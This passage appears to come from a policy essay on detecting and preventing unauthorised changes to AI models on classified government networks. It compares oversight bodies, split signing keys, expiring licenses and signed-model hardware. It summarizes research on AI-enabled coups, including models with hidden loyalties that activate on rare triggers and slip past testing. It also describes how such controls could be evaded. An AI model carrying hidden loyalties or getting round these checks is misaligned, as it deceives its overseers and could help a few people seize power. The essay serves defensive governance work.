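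The alarm has to reach someone outside the team, such as the agency's security office or its inspector general. The remedy is then quick, because the agency's leaders would have to answer for a change they never approved. They can restore e65a that afternoon, suspend the analysts' access and cancel the contract. The existing checks could handle this case if someone ran them.

### An agency head orders the change and bars the watchdog

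If the director of the CIA orders the swap and forbids the inspector general to examine it, the verifier still records c118, but the director decides who reads those records and can have the verifier unplugged. The engineers who load the file know about the change, as do any testers the agency asks to approve it.

A director who blocks the inspector general must give the intelligence committees reasons within seven days. The director might write only that an inspection would have endangered a sensitive operation. The committees could question the director in a closed hearing and try to cut funds in the next spending bill, though the bill might take months. The president could overrule or dismiss the director in an afternoon, so the outcome depends largely on whether the president objects to the director's decision.

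The director can also make the records show no problem by having the agency's own testers approve c118. Requiring testers from another department to sign would prevent this, unless their own superiors told them to sign.

### A president orders it inside a waived program

In the hardest case, the president tells the defense secretary to run c118 inside a waived special access program. Only people on the program's access list could notice, perhaps a few dozen engineers, analysts and managers. Baker and colleagues point out that the value of whistleblowers depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Swapping a file on two servers might need fewer than ten people.

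The secretary would have to tell at most eight members of Congress about the program, and even they might not learn that its model had changed.

If one of them found out, the president could dismiss an inspector general who pursued the matter, revoke engineers' clearances and pardon anyone who had broken a federal law. Prosecuting the president would be difficult even after he left office. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for using their core constitutional powers and presumptive immunity for other official acts. Congress could still withhold money or impeach the president, but conviction requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Most members of Congress may not know the program exists, and they would have to learn about it before Congress could take either step.

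### The argument that AI could help a few people seize power

A president who wants to abuse power has historically needed other people's help. Seizing power, for example, has required soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the government afterward. Some of them may refuse, and a leader who expects refusals may not try. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials, so that a much smaller group could seize power.

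The researchers describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law or the institution. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system, so that it seems to serve everyone until a critical moment. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems for planning, hacking or designing weapons, while courts, legislators and the rest of the military had nothing comparable.

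They recommend rules on the legitimate use of government AI systems, including a ban on using them for partisan ends. They want the military to buy AI systems from several suppliers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of those systems to stage a coup. They also want legislators to monitor advanced AI more closely, and they suggest that governments write safeguards into their contracts for buying AI.

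The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements cover eight companies, which already partly meets the recommendation to use several suppliers. But having several suppliers offers little protection if one official can order changes to all their models. A contract requiring a model to refuse unlawful orders has a similar weakness, since a contractor can later train the refusal away. The proposals therefore depend on someone being able to tell whether the model has changed.

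Comparing hashes would help auditors detect whether a leader had altered a model after they tested it. It would not reveal a hidden loyalty that was already there during testing, because the approved file would contain it. Auditors would have to find that loyalty while testing the model, and they could easily miss it if its trigger were rare.

The argument depends on AI systems that can replace a large share of soldiers and officials. Public accounts of the models on classified networks mostly describe tools that help people read, search and organize intelligence. Retraining one of these models to compile files on political opponents would be a serious abuse, but far from a coup. Preventing that smaller abuse is a reason to want the checks even if AI never replaces an army. The risk of a coup is a reason to build them early, since a leader who already controls systems that could replace soldiers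 and officials is unlikely to agree to them.

### Overseers in other countries

Several democracies give their intelligence overseers powers that American overseers lack. The table compares four of these overseers, and the last column covers only each one's own powers.

| Overseer | Can it examine systems itself? | Can it order an agency to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch review committee | Yes | Yes, for certain powers in certain investigations |
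| Norwegian EOS Committee | Yes | No |
| Canadian review agency | It has a right to nearly all information | No |
| British judicial commissioners | Yes | They can refuse to approve a warrant |

The Dutch committee, the CTIVD, oversees the country's civilian and military intelligence services. Its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) describes direct access to all relevant information and systems, the power to question staff under oath, and the right to enter any premises, though entering a home requires the resident's consent. The committee can also hire outside experts, which would solve an American inspector general's problem of finding someone to compare two language models.

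The committee uses this access. A parliamentary inquiry asked it to find out whether the services had targeted critics of the government's coronavirus policy, and the committee concluded that criticism alone had never been a reason to investigate anyone. *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD)* (Van Houwelingen and Heerma, 2026), a written exchange between a member of parliament and the interior minister, discusses a passage in which the committee describes its independent search of the civilian service's systems. An American overseer who suspected that a model was compiling political files would need much the same access.

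Since July 2024 a temporary law, Staatsblad's *Tijdelijke wet onderzoeken AIVD en MIVD naar landen met een offensief cyberprogramma* (2024), has also given the committee some binding powers. The law covers investigations into countries that run offensive hacking programs against the Netherlands. If the committee provisionally finds that a service has used one of the powers listed in the law unlawfully, the minister has three days to respond. The committee then makes its finding final, and the minister has three more days to carry it out. The minister must also inform both chambers of parliament of the finding.

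The committee can impose only two consequences: ending the use of the power, or having the service destroy the data it processed. The minister has two weeks to appeal to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, which hears the case behind closed doors and can appoint technical experts. An appeal doesn't suspend the finding, but an urgent request for temporary relief does until a judge rules on it.

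One of the listed powers is the automated analysis of intercepted metadata, which records who contacted whom and when. If a service used an AI model for this in an investigation that the law covers, the committee could order the service to stop any analysis it found unlawful, but could not order the service to reinstall an earlier version of the model. A model that summarizes informants' reports would be outside these powers. The law expires after four years.

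A dispute over partnerships with private companies shows why the binding powers matter. The committee told the services in December 2023, and the ministers in April 2024, that some of the services' cybersecurity partnerships were unlawful because they lacked an adequate legal basis. The ministers disagreed. The committee had no binding power over these partnerships, so it wrote to parliament in February 2025. The services were still drafting rules for the partnerships at the end of that year.

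Overseers also need enough staff to use their legal powers. Shortly before the temporary law took effect, a critic of the law complained in a berthub.eu blog post, *On the new Dutch Intelligence and Security Law*, that the government had not yet hired the ten additional overseers it had promised. According to the CTIVD, binding oversight of the hacking powers began only in October 2025, 15 months after the law came into force.

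Norway's parliament set up the EOS Committee to check that the secret services don't violate anyone's rights or break the law. EOS-utvalget's *Årsmeldingen for 2025 er overlevert* (2026) explains that the committee works independently of parliament. Under the Oversight Act of 1995, it can demand access to the services' archives, premises and installations. Its decisions about what to examine are binding. A service's staff can have a protest entered in the record, but they must grant access first. In the United States, an agency head can object before an inspection begins, and the inspection may then never happen.

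The Norwegian committee can't give the services orders about anything else. It reports to parliament, and *The EOS Committee’s special report on unlawful data storage* (Færaas, 2026) announced such a report in March on the intelligence service's bulk collection of communications. A 2020 law also lets the committee ask a court in Oslo to stop unlawful bulk collection, in which case a judge makes the binding decision. The services keep some control over what the public learns. According to the EOS Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), whoever issued a piece of information decides whether it is classified, and each service sees the passages about itself before publication.

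Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has a legal right to almost any information that a federal department holds, apart from cabinet secrets. It can review any department's national security work, so an agency couldn't escape review by moving a model to a military command. But its findings are only recommendations. Certain intelligence activities can't begin unless a separate official, the Intelligence Commissioner, approves them.

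Britain applies more of its control before surveillance begins. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's decision to issue a surveillance warrant normally needs approval from a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, before it takes effect. In an urgent case the minister can act first, but a commissioner must review the decision within three working days. The commissioners also inspect the agencies and can demand access to their systems. A Technology Advisory Panel advises them on how new technology affects surveillance and privacy. The panel could help a commissioner understand a changed model, but the act doesn't require a warrant to name which version of a model will search the collected data.

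None of these bodies appears to have published a comparison of a running AI model with its approved version. The Dutch committee announced in September 2025 that it would survey how the services use AI and automated data analysis, and estimate the risks to citizens. It will then decide whether to investigate the lawfulness of those uses, which could lead to an inspection of a particular model.

### Objections to an automatic stop

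Military officers and intelligence officials would have good reason to resist a check that can switch off their models. Voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and an inspector who can disable a tool during an operation has some of that command without having been elected. Hegseth made a similar objection to Anthropic, although an inspector, unlike Anthropic, has no products to sell.

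Commanders also need equipment to work when communications fail. A data center may lose contact with the official who renews its license, or an enemy may kill that official. A false alarm could also endanger a ship's crew if it stopped a model that was helping them identify incoming missiles.

A mechanism that can stop every model would be a target for enemies, because a foreign spy who stole its key could switch off all of a country's military models on the first day of a war. Each added inspector or key holder is also another person who could leak secrets. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can centralize information and power. They recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement when a verification tool can also enforce rules.

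These objections are strongest against a device that shuts a model down immediately. The servers could instead return to the last approved version, say, three days after a mismatch. Analysts would still have a working model, without the unapproved change. A commander could postpone the return in an emergency, and the system would automatically notify a named official outside the department. The Dutch and British laws both allow urgent action before an independent decision. A president could abuse the emergency exception too, but each use would leave a record.

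### Keys that several institutions share

One way to build in an independent decision is to encrypt a model's files and divide the key among several institutions. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key without giving any one holder a usable part of it.

A secret number, 7, can be split among three holders using the line y = 7 + 3x. The Pentagon gets the value at x = 1, which is 10, a national laboratory gets the value at x = 2, which is 13, and a judge gets the value at x = 3, which is 16. Any two holders can work out the line and recover the secret. For example, the Pentagon and the laboratory can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so they subtract 3 from 10 to get 7. One holder alone learns nothing useful, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers, and they use a curve instead of a line when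 three holders are required.

Suppose any two of the three holders (the Pentagon, the laboratory and the judge) can unlock the model. If each is reachable 99% of the time, at least two are reachable 99.97% of the time. But the Pentagon and the laboratory both answer to the president, who could use them to unlock the model without the judge. Requiring all three holders would prevent this, but the model could then be unlocked only 97% of the time.

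*Bowsher v. Synar* probably rules out the Government Accountability Office as the outside holder, because only Congress can remove its head. Judges are a more promising choice because they already approve some secret surveillance, but a judge's approval of a military tool would still face a constitutional challenge.

A divided key also protects only the encrypted copy. Once the holders have unlocked the model, an administrator who can read the server's memory might save an unencrypted copy and retrain it. The agency could also download an open model and train it to do the same job. The institutions would do better to divide the key that signs the manifest, so that no single department could approve c118. This would work only if the servers rejected files without that signature.

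### Licenses that run out

Under current law, if an agency blocks an inspection, the model keeps running unless someone stops it. With an expiring license, the model would stop unless an inspector confirmed that it matched the approved version. The CIA director could still bar the inspector, but would lose the model a few weeks later.

The simplest way to make these checks binding needs no new hardware. Congress could make every authorization to operate a classified model expire after 90 days unless an independent inspector certified a match. Administrators could still run the model after its authorization expired, but they would be operating an unauthorized system, and some would probably refuse.

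A chip could enforce the same rule. Ansari describes a proposal for an allowance that shrinks with every calculation the chip performs. Thousands of security blocks spread across the chip would each check the license and control part of the logic that the chip needs to work. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an NVIDIA H100. Disabling them all would be hard because there are so many, but they have no protective enclosure.

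This could work across an air gap. As in attestation, a fresh random number from the chip would prevent the agency from reusing an old license. Staff would carry the number out on a disk, the licensing body would sign it together with a new allowance, and staff would bring the signed file back. The chip would check the signature against a public key that the manufacturer had built into it.

A model that uses all of its 500 billion weights for each token performs roughly two operations per weight, or about 10¹² operations per token. An office that processes 100 million tokens a day would therefore need about 10²⁰ operations a day, and a 30-day license would need an allowance of about 3 × 10²¹.

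The allowance limits how much the chip calculates, not which model it runs, so the office could run c118 all month. The license restrains the office only because the inspector will check the model before renewal, so a shorter license protects more but creates more work. Ansari cites an assessment that such hardware mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes. The H100 already counts its operations, and engineers could adapt those counters more cheaply. But the manufacturer designed them for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's firmware.

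### Machines that run only signed models

Many phones won't start an operating system without the manufacturer's signature. An AI server could similarly load only models signed by, for example, two departments and a judge. It would check the weights, adapters, system prompt and filter settings before answering the first question. In the first case, c118 would not load.

The same restriction would bind an agency head who doesn't control the signing key, but only on machines that enforce it. Ordinary AI servers will run any file, and the agency could buy a pair through another program or keep some when it replaces its older equipment. A law could require every classified data center to use only restricted machines. This would make inspectors' work simpler because any unrestricted server would itself be a violation, though they would still have to find it.

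An owner with a good laboratory might also defeat the restriction by opening the machine, just as it might defeat the security hardware that attests to what a server has loaded. Baker and colleagues add that some existing AI chips may be too insecure to use and would need replacing, which would be expensive for a department that has just filled its data centers.

### Payments that require a certificate

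Congress could avoid the hardware problems by allowing payments for a classified model only while the agency holds a current certificate of a match. Before approving a cloud company's monthly bill, an official would have to confirm that the certificate is on file.

That official has a personal reason to look for it. Under federal law, an officer who certifies an improper payment may have to repay the money. Deliberately spending money that Congress has not provided is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, although prosecutions are almost unknown. A junior payments officer may not want to take that risk for a director's project.

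The cloud company also has a reason to care, since it wouldn't get paid without the certificate. It might insist on seeing the certificate before loading a new version. Two organizations would then be checking that the version was certified, which nobody had to do before.

Withholding money would work slowly, however, because an agency that owns its servers has already paid for most of what it needs, and running a few altered servers adds almost nothing to the electricity bill. A president could also tell officials that the condition unconstitutionally restricts his power as commander in chief, and the Justice Department might advise them that they could safely ignore it. Congress would then have to sue or withhold something larger.

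The table applies the four designs to the three cases. The judgments in it are inferences, because nobody has tested any of these designs on a classified network.

| Design | A unit acts secretly | An agency head orders the change | A president orders the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided signing key | Prevents formal approval | Prevents it if an outsider must sign | Prevents it only if the president can't replace the outsider |
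| Expiring license | Exposes the change at renewal | Makes it costly to bar the inspector | Depends on who issues the license |
| Machines that run only signed models | Strong | Strong until the agency obtains other machines | Weak, because he can order the use of other machines |
| Payment certificates | Weak, because the amounts are tiny | Strong but slow | Depends on Congress finding out and holding firm |

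An expiring license that an inspector from outside the agency must renew looks like the best first step. It addresses the case where an agency head refuses an inspection, and its simplest version needs a change in the law but no new chips.

### What nuclear weapon locks restrain

The United States has built devices like these before, for its nuclear weapons. Around 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by very few Americans. An allied pilot or a rogue American officer might have been able to use one without permission. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. A crew can't arm a locked weapon without a code from higher command, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

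The armed forces also require that no one be alone with a nuclear weapon and that two officers turn their keys together to launch a Minuteman missile. A similar rule for AI models would cost little. Loading new weights could require one administrator from the agency and one from another department, each with half of the password.

The military's worry about availability sometimes undermined the locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros so that a missing code could never delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Even if the Air Force is right, an agency under pressure to keep a model running would be tempted to do something similar with a license key.

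All these devices enforce orders from above. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and needs no agreement from the defense secretary, Congress or a court. The locks make unauthorized use less likely, but they do nothing to prevent a launch the president wants. A lock on AI models would work the same way if the executive branch held the codes. It would stop the team of 40 analysts, and it might stop an agency head if another department held a code, but the president could have the codes brought to him.

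Officers can still refuse an illegal order, and a former head of US Strategic Command told senators in 2017 that he would have done so. In August 1974, shortly before President Nixon resigned, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. He had no legal power to veto such orders, so his instruction could work only if the officers who received them chose to call him.
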